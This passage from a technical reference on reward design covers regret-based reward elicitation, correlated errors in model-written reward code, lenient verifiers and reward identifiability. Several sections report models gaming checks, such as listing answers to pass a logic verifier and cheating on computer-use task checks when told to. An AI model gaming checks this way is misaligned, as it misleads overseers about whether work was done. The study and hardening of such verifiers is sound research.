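Questions of this kind cannot reveal the weight of something absent from the training environment, such as lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) therefore also varies the environments. Its method searches for environments where the current reward might lead to high regret, and the designer provides a new reward after seeing them.

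### A set of possible rewards

All these methods need prior probabilities and a model of the designer's mistakes, but Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use neither. They start with the set $\mathcal R$ of feasible rewards, those consistent with what the designer has said so far, and look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them.

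They describe a policy by a list $f$ of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The return under reward $r$ is then the product $r \cdot f$, and the policy they want solves

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{r \in \mathcal R}\;\max_{g}\;(r \cdot g - r \cdot f),$$

where $g$ ranges over all other policies. The world is fixed here, and an imaginary adversary picks the feasible reward under which $f$ has the highest regret, whereas in environment design the adversary picks a level. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) lets both the dynamics and the reward differ across a finite list of possibilities, so each entry can be a pair $(d, r)$.

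An invented example shows how this differs from the worst-case planning in Lavaland. A mouse can visit either the corner, which is worth 1, or the cheese, which is worth between 0 and 10, but not both. A mouse that maximises its worst-case return always goes to the corner, because the cheese may be worthless. Compared with the better choice, it could lose up to 9 by going to the corner, but at most 1 by going to the cheese. The policy with the least maximum regret goes to the cheese with probability 0.9, and its expected loss is never more than 0.9.

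The designer can then answer a question such as "Is the cheese worth at least 5?" If the answer is yes, the mouse should always go to the cheese, even though the cheese's exact value is still unknown.

Regan and Boutilier found the same pattern in 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown reward values. They asked about states that mattered to the current policy or to the adversary's. On average, the system found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions, when the ranges of possible reward values still totalled 67.8% of their original width. In a problem about allocating computing resources, with 900 combinations of state and action, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. People may therefore be able to leave most of their goal unstated and still get the behaviour they want, at least in a known world. Which parts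 can stay unstated depends on the world, so new levels may require new questions.

### Three programs that agree

Now suppose that the clues are reward programs written by a generator. In this example, which is original to this reference, the goal is equally likely beforehand to be the cheese or the corner. In a separating maze, where the cheese is away from the corner, each program has a 0.9 probability of rewarding the right place. The likelihood formula gives this probability for a choice between the two programs when $\beta = \ln 9$, or about 2.2, if the mouse always goes where the program rewards it.

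One program that rewards the cheese is nine times as probable if the goal is the cheese as if it is the corner, so it gives odds of 9 to 1. If three programs are independent and all reward the cheese, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.1^3} = 9^3 = 729.$$

Programs from mazes with the cheese in the corner add nothing, because the formula makes both programs equally likely there whatever the goal is.

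But a generator may read the request once and write all three programs from that reading. If the reading is right with probability 0.9, all three programs will reward the cheese with probability 0.9 if the goal is the cheese and 0.1 if it is the corner. The odds are 9 to 1, the same as for a single program. This holds whether the reading is a mistake or an insight into what people want, because copying it adds no evidence.

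A mixture of the two cases is more realistic. Let $c$ be the probability that a single reading determines the whole batch, and suppose the programs are otherwise independent. If $n$ programs all reward the cheese, the odds are

$$\frac{0.9c + (1-c)\,0.9^n}{0.1c + (1-c)\,0.1^n}.$$

| Programs, all rewarding the cheese | Odds if independent ($c = 0$) | Odds if $c = 0.1$ | Odds if one reading determines all ($c = 1$) |
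|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 729 | 68 | 9 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 40 | 9 |
| 100 | $9^{100}$ | 9 | 9 |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the programs share a reading reduces 729 to about 68. With more programs, agreement eventually becomes weaker evidence, because a hundred independent programs would almost certainly include some mistakes. If all hundred agree, they probably came from one reading.

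*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a general formula for the same problem in voting. If each pair of $N$ votes has correlation $\rho$, the votes are equivalent to about $N/(1 + (N-1)\rho)$ independent votes. At $\rho = 0.3$, a hundred votes are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones, and adding more votes cannot raise this above 3.4.

### Why independence fails for a generator

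Ratner and colleagues assume that, given the true goal, the designer writes each reward by looking only at its own environment. They call this independence a "reasonable simplifying assumption", and it is plausible for people who make unrelated mistakes with sliders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model implicitly treats mistakes as independent, and they leave systematic errors to future work.

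Software engineers have relied on a similar assumption of independent errors when running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. In 1986, Knight and Leveson found that programmers who worked separately from one specification still tended to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents. They counted 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently, and traced many of the failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Using different models would not remove this source of error, since they would all read the same request.

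Repeated samples from one model can look more independent than they are. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, on numerical estimation questions, one model's answers scattered almost independently around its average answer to each question. But that average could be wrong, and different models' averages tended to err in the same direction. Similarly, a hundred reward programs could differ in many details and still share one misreading of the request.

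A second independence assumption concerns the world. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that maximise an imperfect proxy reward $\hat r$ in place of the true reward $r^*$. They assume that

$$\hat r \perp \rho^* \mid r^*,$$

where $\rho^*$ is the environment. Once the true goal is known, learning about the environment gives no further information about the proxy, including where it is wrong. This is sensible if someone writes the objective without knowing where the agent will operate.

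It can fail badly when one model writes both the world and the reward, as another example invented for this reference shows. The true goal is the cheese, and the generator interprets the request correctly 90% of the time. When it does, it follows custom and puts the cheese in the corner in nine mazes out of ten. When it misinterprets the request as being about the corner, it treats the cheese as decoration and puts it elsewhere in nine mazes out of ten.

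Out of 100 mazes, 90 then come from the correct reading and ten from the wrong one. Nine mazes in each group have the cheese away from the corner, so the code is wrong in 10% of all mazes but in half of the separating ones. Someone who knows the true goal can still learn from the position of the cheese how likely the code is to be wrong, which the assumption rules out. In the earlier notation, $q = 0.5$, and training gives the cheese policy no advantage over the corner policy.

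Dependence between the reward and the world isn't always harmful. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a proxy must contain an enormous amount of information about people's preferences before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Much of that information is needed because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. A generator that writes the world has a better idea of what can happen in it, so its reward may need less of this information. The advantage disappears when the agent moves to a world the generator didn't write.

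Their model also implies a limit on how much generated code can reveal about the goal. If the designer's preferences reach the proxy only through a message of $k$ bits, the proxy contains at most $k$ bits of information about those preferences. So a thousand reward programs generated from one request can contain no more information about the goal than the request does. A language model also contains information about what people usually want, such as that they dislike driving into lava. This information belongs in the prior, $P(w)$, and counting it again for each program would exaggerate the evidence.

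### Better ways to use generated code as evidence

One remedy is to have the generator write rewards for requests whose goals people already know, then measure how often it errs and how often its errors coincide. These measurements would replace an assumed $\beta$. Unlike Alice, a generator can write ten thousand rewards for such a test. The measurements would be most useful if the test requests were as ambiguous as the real ones.

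The measurements should also include which programs the generator *could* have written. Suppose the simulator gives reward code the mouse's coordinates but not the cheese's. The generator has to reward a fixed place, so it writes code for the corner even when the goal is the cheese. An observer who thinks both programs were available would treat the corner code as 9-to-1 evidence that the goal is the corner, when it is no evidence either way. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that some mistakes about a person's options are harmless on average, but others can lead a robot to infer the opposite of what it should.

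Another remedy, suggested by Regan and Boutilier's method, is to put every reward the generator writes into the feasible set. A set contains each reward only once, so a hundred copies of a mistake count no more than one, but a single mistake also counts as much as ninety-nine correct programs. If the set contains both the cheese and the corner, each worth 1, the policy with the least maximum regret goes to each half the time, however many programs favoured the cheese. Asking a person one question would settle which reward is right. But if every program rewards the corner, the cheese isn't in the set, and the method gives no reason to ask.

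### Disagreement among sampled rewards

Disagreement between programs can at least show where the generator is unsure. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, use it to reduce the amount of simulation that a search like Eureka's needs. Their system, URDP, asks a language model for $K$ reward functions and divides each into components, such as a term for speed and a term for balance. The uncertainty of a component $r_i$ is

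$$U(r_i) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of samples with a nearly identical component}}{K},$$

where "nearly identical" means a similarity above 0.95 in either wording or meaning. A component that recurs in 12 of 16 samples has an uncertainty of 0.25. The system discards redundant reward functions before any training and uses the scores to guide a separate search for the weight of each component.

On 35 robot tasks, URDP needed 52.4% as many simulations as Eureka to reach its best reward. With equal numbers of simulations, it succeeded 67.5% of the time on a set of two-handed tasks, compared with 46.6% for Eureka. Without the uncertainty filter, URDP reached similar success rates but needed more simulations. So the filter mainly saved computation, and the separate search for the weights probably did more to improve quality.

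The rarity of a reward component doesn't show whether it is a mistake or a good idea. Yang and colleagues treat consistent answers as reliable, but components with an uncertainty above 0.9 were often ideas that human designers had not used. When the researchers removed these components from the reward for a robot hand, the trained policy got worse.

The score is also a poor measure of uncertainty about the goal. If the model always interprets a request for cheese as being about the corner, the corner component appears in every sample and its uncertainty is 0. Two programs can also look different but reward the same behaviour. Inverse reward design would treat them as equivalent because it compares rewards by the behaviour they produce, whereas URDP compares their code. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also scores components by similarity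 of text and meaning, and has the model rewrite the most uncertain ones.

*RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares model-written rewards by their effects. It calls them "reward hypotheses", but the hypotheses are about which reward will be most useful at a given stage of training, not about what a hidden goal might be. The method copies a partly trained agent, trains each copy briefly on a different reward, and compares the copies on a shared measure of success. The rankings were unreliable while the agent was still weak. The shared measure has to exist beforehand, so the method takes the goal as given instead of inferring it.

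Sampled rewards could be better evidence of the hidden goal if people compared them in separating levels, where the rewards lead to different behavior. Suppose ten programs written for the same request all send the mouse to the same place when the cheese is in the corner, but split between two places when it isn't. A person could be shown the second kind of maze and asked where the mouse should go, much as *Assisted Robust Reward Design* looks for environments where the current reward may fail. The answer would be evidence from outside the model that wrote the programs, so its errors would be less likely to match those in the code.

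## How far model-written rewards stray from the request

All three views depend on how often reward code contains mistakes and whether different programs share them. Published error rates for generated environments differ greatly, partly because they cover different faults.

Sometimes the task is impossible in the generated world, sometimes a check rejects good work, and sometimes the code rewards the wrong behaviour. Only the third fault trains a model towards a different goal.

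### Which faults can change the goal

The cheese mazes show the difference. The table below is original to this reference and covers only separating levels, where the cheese is away from the corner.

| Fault in the level | Return of cheese policy | Return of corner policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Walls surround the cheese | 0 | 0 |
| The check rejects a mouse that reached the cheese | 0 | 0 |
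| The check accepts either place | 1 | 1 |
| The code rewards only the corner | 0 | 1 |

When the two policies earn the same, training has no reason to prefer either. Let $z$ be the share of separating levels where this happens and let $q$, as before, be the share where the code rewards only the corner. The cheese policy comes out ahead in the remaining share, $1 - z - q$, so its overall advantage is

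$$\alpha\big((1 - z - q) - q\big) = \alpha(1 - z - 2q).$$

With $z = 0$, this is the earlier formula, $\alpha(1-2q)$. Impossible tasks and overly strict checks can shrink the advantage but can't reverse it on their own. They make a reversal easier, though, because they leave fewer correct levels to outweigh the miswritten ones. With $z = 0.5$, the corner policy wins once $q$ exceeds 0.25.

### Reward code for grid worlds

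*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined faulty reward code in MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world puzzles. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards for nine of these puzzles and for four simulated-robot tasks. In the puzzle DoorKey-8×8, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The game gives a reward only at the end, so the extra code rewards earlier steps, a technique called reward shaping. The game also records whether the agent reached the goal, so the researchers could tell when an agent collected reward without solving the puzzle.

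The audit found two recurring problems in the programs. One is *reward flooding*, in which small rewards for ordinary actions add up to more than the reward for finishing. A program that gave 0.02 for every step forward produced an agent that walked in circles and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. The other is misunderstanding the simulator, for example by using the wrong number for an action. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to help. Flooding teaches the agent a different goal, while a tiny bonus only leaves it without guidance. The audit was qualitative and doesn't count how many programs had each problem, so it can't supply a value for $q$.

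At the end of training on DoorKey-8×8, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without any extra reward, 58.3% on average with rewards that Haiku wrote in one attempt, and 100% with a reward that people wrote. The standard deviation across Haiku's ten programs was 47.3 points, which is close to the largest possible, so most of them must have worked either almost perfectly or hardly at all. On a puzzle with lava to avoid, generated rewards lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%.

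Wang, Tang and colleagues then treated reward writing as debugging. An agent trains briefly on the new program. If it earns a lot of reward but seldom succeeds, or if both reward and success are low, Haiku receives a warning along with the results and rewrites the program. After up to three rounds, success on DoorKey-8×8 rose to 97.6%.

To find out how much success depended on the program, the researchers trained agents on every combination of five programs and five random seeds. The choice of program accounted for 96% of the variance in success, though with only five programs the 95% interval is wide, from 66% to 100%. On another puzzle, KeyCorridor, the share was 50%, with an interval from 0% to 90%. These figures measure how much the choice of program matters, not how many programs are bad, since a single bad program among five could produce a very high share.

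How much the debugging contributed is less clear. When Haiku received the results of each trial but no information about typical mistakes, success on DoorKey-8×8 was only 68.6%. Adding a general list of typical mistakes, without any specific warning, raised it to 87.6%. The list may therefore account for much of the improvement, although with ten runs per version, neither step's effect was statistically clear.

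In a stricter comparison, the researchers gave the model a full description of the simulator and the list of mistakes from the start, and varied only whether it could revise its program after a trial. They tested Haiku and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on two puzzles each. Average success was higher with revision in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

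Each of these comparisons is within one model, so they don't test whether newer models write better rewards, though Opus 5's first attempts led to 91.1% and 84.2% success on the two puzzles, compared with 79.2% and 52.1% for Haiku's. With the fuller description, an automatic check found no invalid actions or undocumented fields in any model's programs, which suggests that many of the earlier misunderstandings came from how little the original prompt explained.

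The debugging method works badly without a reliable measure of success. The simulated running tasks have no yes-or-no criterion for success, so the system recorded every run as a failure. It therefore warned of reward hacking in every round, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

### Websites where the task cannot be done

The MiniGrid puzzles were solvable, since people had built them. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 websites, including shops and banks, with 6,842 tasks. A search program found a way to complete only 48.6% of the tasks within a limited number of steps. Typical faults were forms without a submit button and links to missing pages.

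The researchers' system looks for such faults with ordinary code and several language-model reviewers, then repairs them one at a time. After the repairs, the search program could complete 94.8% of the tasks. People's success rate rose from 36.9% to 91.4%, so the repairs didn't just suit the search program.

Repair also improved learning. A small agent trained on the fully repaired sites completed 58.7% of tasks on sites it had not seen. When the researchers left out the reviewer that looks for impossible tasks, the share of feasible tasks fell to 75.6% and the agent's success rate to 38.5%. The most common faults, such as placeholder text or a badly formatted price, did much less damage than the rarer faults that made a task impossible.

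The agents' results on websites outside the study are more convincing, because those sites have their own measures of success. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent trained on the raw sites succeeded 29.6% of the time. Training on repaired sites with a reward only for finishing raised this to 37.2%, and adding rewards for partial progress raised it to 43.8%.

How the system measured partial progress mattered too. A score based on visible activity, such as clicks and filled-in forms, was high for many attempts that failed. A language model that judged the rendered page was more accurate but still overrated attempts when the page looked right but the database was wrong. Either score could teach an agent to make a page look finished. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues instead computed progress from the database, and this score matched actual success closely.

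Even the 94.8% figure is weak evidence about how often rewards are miswritten. The generator wrote both the instruction for each task and the condition for completing it, and the search tests only whether an agent can meet the condition. Suppose the instruction is to cancel an order but the condition checks that an order exists. The search would count this task as feasible, and an agent could earn full reward by placing an order.

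### Code, a model, or both as the check

Agent World Model, the system that builds app-like environments from a list of names, has a smaller share of impossible tasks than EnvScaler, a similar system. Wang, Xu and colleagues used two language models to review 100 Agent World Model environments. One labelled 14.0% of the tasks as blocked and the other 11.5%, compared with 57.1% and 46.8% for EnvScaler. Most of the Agent World Model environments still contained bugs, but many of these affected only unusual inputs.

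The researchers also trained agents with three kinds of check. In the first, a model reads the record of the agent's actions and decides whether the agent succeeded. In the second, code compares the database before and after the run. The third, combined check gives the code's findings to the model, which makes the final decision. The table shows the agents' success rates on τ²-bench, an outside test in which an agent handles customer-service requests.

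| Size of agent (parameters) | Before training | Model only | Code only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 15.8% | 15.7% | 14.9% | 22.6% |
| 8 billion | 26.4% | 26.4% | 29.6% | 33.5% |
| 14 billion | 36.7% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

The combined check worked best for agents of every size. The largest agent got worse when it trained with either simpler check. Wang, Xu and colleagues say that code alone tends to reject good work when something in the environment goes wrong, such as an incomplete update. By the argument above, such rejections should mostly weaken training, so they may not fully explain why the agent got worse. Another possible reason is that τ²-bench involves conversation with a customer, which the training tasks did not.

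To test the combined check's reliability, the researchers had it judge 100 runs five times each. The reward flipped between repeated judgements at a rate of 9.2% with GPT-5.1 as the model, 18.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% with Qwen3.5. These rates measure a judge's consistency, so a judge that made the same mistake every time would have a flip rate of zero. Such mistakes are more worrying than random flips, which tend to average out over training. The experiment also can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the generator, and GPT-5 had both roles in training.

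Measuring accuracy requires correct answers from people. For *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 450 runs of agents in a simulated smartphone. A judge that relied on a language model alone agreed with the labels 72% of the time, about the same as OMNI-EPIC's success checks (72.7%). It passed 83% of the successful runs (recall 0.83), but nearly half of the runs it passed had failed (precision 0.53). An agent trained with this judge would often receive reward for failures.

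A more structured check had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. It compares each of the agent's changes with a list of the changes a correct solution needs, and uses a language model only for flexible parts such as the wording of a message. But people wrote those lists. If the generator wrote them instead, the check could be just as exact but compare the agent's changes with the wrong solution.

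### What agents learn from lenient checks

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, directly tested what happens when a check accepts wrong work. Zhang trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 short Python exercises. In one version of the experiment, the model earned a reward if its program passed the exercise's roughly three original tests. In the other, it had to pass about 105 extra tests. The two versions were otherwise the same, and each ran five times for 400 training steps. Zhang registered the main analysis before running the experiment.

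The version with the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On new exercises, graded with the extra tests, it did only 0.20 points worse, and the upper bound on that difference, 0.75, was well within the margin of 1.5 that Zhang had set beforehand. So the lenient tests made training look more successful than it was but had little measurable effect on the model's ability.

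Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Of these, 47.57% were wrong (95% interval, 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the others failed because of problems with the extra tests, which sometimes rejected correct code or used inputs the exercise didn't allow. Counting all 2,821 programs as wrong would have about doubled the estimate of how often the original tests rewarded wrong work.

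The wrongly rewarded programs were concentrated in certain exercises, and Zhang could predict which ones by testing samples from the untrained model. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training. It also did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models, although the experiment could have missed a modest rise for one model.

This fits the table row where the check accepts either place. When a right and a wrong program both pass, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. Among groups of attempts with at least one pass, about 12% had only wrong programs passing, and in those groups the reward did favour wrong work. But the wrong programs had little in common. On the exercise that produced the most of them, all 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong differed from one another, so there was no single error for the model to learn.

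Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a task in which a model reads descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and writes a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "trains with a red car go east". A simple check tests whether the rule gives the right direction for every train. A model can pass this check on any problem by listing each train's direction instead of finding a rule. A stricter check renames the trains and tests the rule again, so that only a real rule passes.

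The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, one with the simple check and one with the stricter check. For the copy trained with the simple check, rewards on the two checks were similar until about step 250. After that, the reward on the simple check kept rising while the reward on the stricter check levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. For the copy trained with the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, but the difference is large and only the check changed between runs.

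Listing the answers gets the same reward as finding a rule, so by the simple calculation the check shouldn't favour either. That calculation assumes the agent can do both equally well, which is false when the rule is hard to find. Likewise, if the check accepts either the cheese or the corner, a mouse that usually gets lost on the way to the cheese will learn to run to the corner.

Models that companies had already trained showed the same pattern. GPT-5 nano used the shortcut on 368 of 1,000 tasks, almost all in the harder half, while the more capable GPT-5 used it on four. Some models trained with automatic checks, including Olmo-3-32B, never used it, but Olmo-3.1-32B, which had gone through more of the same training, used it 13 times.

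### Repairing checks without rejecting good work

Making checks stricter is the obvious remedy, but it risks rejecting good work. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026). They first asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 computer-use tasks from five task sets, without showing them the checks' code. The models found a way to cheat on 409 of the tasks, or 22%.

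To fix this, they first move the check to a separate workspace that the agent can't alter. Then a language model tries to earn the reward without doing the task, and whenever it succeeds, a repair step changes the check. The system accepts a repair only if a reviewer approves it, known good solutions still pass, and a model that hasn't seen the check can still do the task honestly.

The model in this loop was weaker than the models that later tested the result. On 102 tasks from a collection called Terminal Bench, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 69.9% of its attempts to cheat without hints before the repairs and 12.1% after them. Its honest success rate barely changed, from 93.1% to 91.2%. Across all three task collections, Opus 5 could cheat on 295 tasks before the repairs, and on 201 of these it failed in all three attempts afterward. When Opus 5 could read the check's code, it still cheated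 successfully in 63.1% of attempts, down from 99.3%.

Zeng and colleagues also made a single round of repairs with and without the safeguards for good work. Without them, the repaired checks blocked more cheating, so someone who counted only successful attacks would have preferred that repair. It was the worse one, though, because honest success fell to 83.0%, compared with 93.8% with the safeguards.

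These results come from models told to cheat, so they show which checks *could* reward the wrong thing, but not how often a model would find the weakness during training. If a check is based on a misreading of the instruction, an honest solver should fail it and reveal the problem, but the loop can miss the error if the solver misreads the instruction in the same way.

### Mistakes that models share

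The 729-to-1 odds from three agreeing reward programs assumed that programs go wrong independently. Studies of multiple-choice questions give good reason to doubt this, even for programs from different models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions. There were 160 questions that every model got wrong. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one on a typical question. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did.

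The problem also does not go away as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. In one extreme case, two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. These shared errors limited majority voting. A vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

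On a multiple-choice test, a few tempting wrong answers make agreement more likely, whereas reward code can be wrong in endless ways. But the coincident failures that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus found among coding agents suggest that there may be only a few ways to misread a request.

Using one model to check another's work may therefore help less than hoped. In a separate part of the leaky-test study, Zhang had two strong models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, write programs for the Python exercises. Each model then judged its own programs and the other's by reading them. A judge's score was how often it rated a correct program above one that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, so guessing would score 0.5. All four combinations of writer and judge scored between 0.59 and 0.64. The same judges had scored 0.89 and 0.79 on the errors of a much smaller model.

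The strong models' errors were thus hard to spot, whichever model was judging. In the comparison Zhang preregistered, MiMo scored 0.025 lower than DeepSeek at judging DeepSeek's programs, with an interval from 0.090 lower to 0.040 higher. This leaves open whether models are worse at judging their own programs, but any advantage of an outside judge was small compared with the difficulty of spotting the errors.

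### Measuring the error rate in separating levels

Zhang's grid of authors and judges suggests a way to measure $q$, the share of separating levels whose code rewards the wrong goal, though the design described here is original to this reference. An experimenter would collect requests for which people have agreed on the intended goal, and write down a likely misreading of each. Two models would each write worlds, and each would write rewards for its own worlds and for the other's, giving four combinations. The model writing the reward would see the request and the finished world, but not the other model's notes on what the request means. Having the same model write the reward in a fresh session would also show whether mistakes come from reusing one reading of the request or from a tendency of the model itself.

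For each world, people supply two reference solutions, one that pursues the intended goal and one that follows the misreading. In a maze, these are the paths to the cheese and to the corner, and in an app they might be two short lists of actions. The level is separating if the two solutions lead to outcomes that people would judge differently. Running both solutions through the reward code shows which one earns more, without any training. If the misreading earns more, the level counts towards $q$, and if the two earn the same, it counts towards $z$.

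About 400 separating levels per combination would be enough to measure a $q$ of 10% to within three percentage points. If only one level in a hundred is separating, generating the 40,000 levels needed would cost about $23,000 in model fees at Agent World Model's prices. Moving the cheese by hand in ordinary levels would be much cheaper. But a generator that misreads the request may also place the cheese differently, and hand editing would hide this connection. The edited levels are useful for comparing reward writers in the same worlds, but estimating $q$ for actual training requires levels as the generator produced them.

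The experiment should also record how often two reward writers are wrong in the same level. Suppose each is wrong in 10% of separating levels and there are only two places to reward, so they agree whenever both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 1% of the levels, and keeping only the levels where they agree reduces the error rate to 1.2%. If both are wrong in 6%, the same filter leaves an error rate of 6.5%, so adding a second model would cut the error rate by only about a third.

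## Whether varied environments can single out one goal

Good behaviour in a single maze fits many goals. A mouse that runs to the top-left corner may be after the cheese there or the corner itself. The hope behind varied training is that each new maze rules out some of these goals until only one fits good behaviour in all the mazes. People could then work out the intended goal from the environments, without a separate test of success or a theory of how authors make mistakes.

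*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that maximises it. Research in this field shows that behaviour in two environments can be enough to single out the reward function if every environment shares it, but that no number of environments is enough without further assumptions if each has its own.

### Why one world is not enough

Consider a corridor of three cells. The mouse starts in the first cell and can step left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches the cheese in the third. The only reward is 1 for the step onto the cheese, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Now give each cell $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add

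$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$. In this example, the middle cell has a potential of 5 and the others have 0.

| Step | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left from the first cell (the mouse stays put) | 0 | 0 |
| Right from the first cell | 0 | 4.5 |
| Left from the middle cell | 0 | −5 |
| Right from the middle cell, onto the cheese | 1 | −4 |

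The new reward leaves the best policy unchanged, although it seems to favour the middle cell and punish eating cheese. A mouse that goes straight to the cheese earns $4.5 - 0.9 \times 4 = 0.9$, as before, and a mouse that steps to the middle and back earns $4.5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0$. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, so the return of every policy from a given starting cell changes by the same amount. This kind of change to the reward is called *potential-based shaping*.

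*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogues the changes to a reward that leave behaviour in a given environment the same. Which changes these are depends on whether the observed agent always takes a best action or sometimes takes worse ones, choosing an action less often the worse it is.

| Change to the reward | Does an optimal agent act differently? | Does a noisy agent act differently? |
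|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | No | No |
| Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, with the same average | No | No |
| Doubling every reward | No | Yes |
| Making a bad action worse | No | Yes |

The last row matters most in practice. An optimal mouse that always walks around lava shows that lava is worse than the detour, but not by how much. Noise in the mouse's choices helps, because the frequency of a mistake shows how much reward it loses. Noise cannot help with steps that never happen, such as touching lava in a world without lava. Skalse and colleagues show that this gap remains even if people compare every possible pair of short stretches of behaviour.

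### What a second world can reveal

Suppose someone blocks the way right from the first cell of the corridor and digs a tunnel to the left that leads to the middle cell. A mouse with the original reward takes the tunnel and then steps onto the cheese. A mouse with the new reward, interpreted as a fixed table of values for each action in each cell, keeps trying to move right, hits the wall, and receives 4.5 each time. The changed layout therefore distinguishes two rewards that produce the same behavior in the old corridor.

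Varied environments can separate the two rewards only if the reward depends on just the cell and the action. If it may also depend on where the mouse lands, the shaping term changes with the layout, and the same behaviour is optimal under both rewards in every world with that discount factor. No experiment on behaviour could then distinguish the rewards, but the distinction would not matter for choosing how to act in those worlds.

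*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity about rewards. *Representational* ambiguity, which the paper calls superficial, is between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, like the same payment in dollars or in cents. *Experimental* ambiguity is between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the environments tried so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment, so further experiments can remove it.

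They prove that few experiments are needed if the experimenter can build any environment. In their setting, the reward depends only on the state, and the experimenter sees an optimal policy for each environment. The first experiments offer the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, in a knockout tournament that finds the best state. A second tournament finds the worst. The remaining experiments let the agent either stay in a given state or take a gamble between the best and the worst. If it prefers the gamble, the next one has worse odds, and the odds at which its preference switches give the value of that state. With $d$ states and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the number of environments grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$. For 100 states and a tolerance of 0.01, the procedure takes about 21 environments.

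Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With the best single maze they found, the largest error in the inferred reward was above 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many remaining rewards as possible, that error fell to 0.27. With 25 random mazes it was 0.97 at best, and further random mazes seemed to add little.

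Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, where a teacher who knows the true reward picks the environments and the feedback. In grid worlds with lava, rewards taught this way led to almost no regret in held-out layouts, while the same amount of feedback spread evenly over the layouts left some regret. A generator that writes mazes from a request is closer to the random experimenter, since nothing makes it write the mazes that would distinguish between the remaining goals.

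### Two worlds with one reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, ask when two worlds are enough, even if nobody designed them for the purpose. Their agent maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied, with a weight $\lambda$ on the bonus. Such an agent takes every action sometimes, and better ones more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - v(s)}{\lambda}\right).$$

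Here $v(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, meaning the best expected total of reward and bonus from there on. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Taking logarithms in the first equation and substituting the second gives the reward in terms of the policy and the values:

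$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

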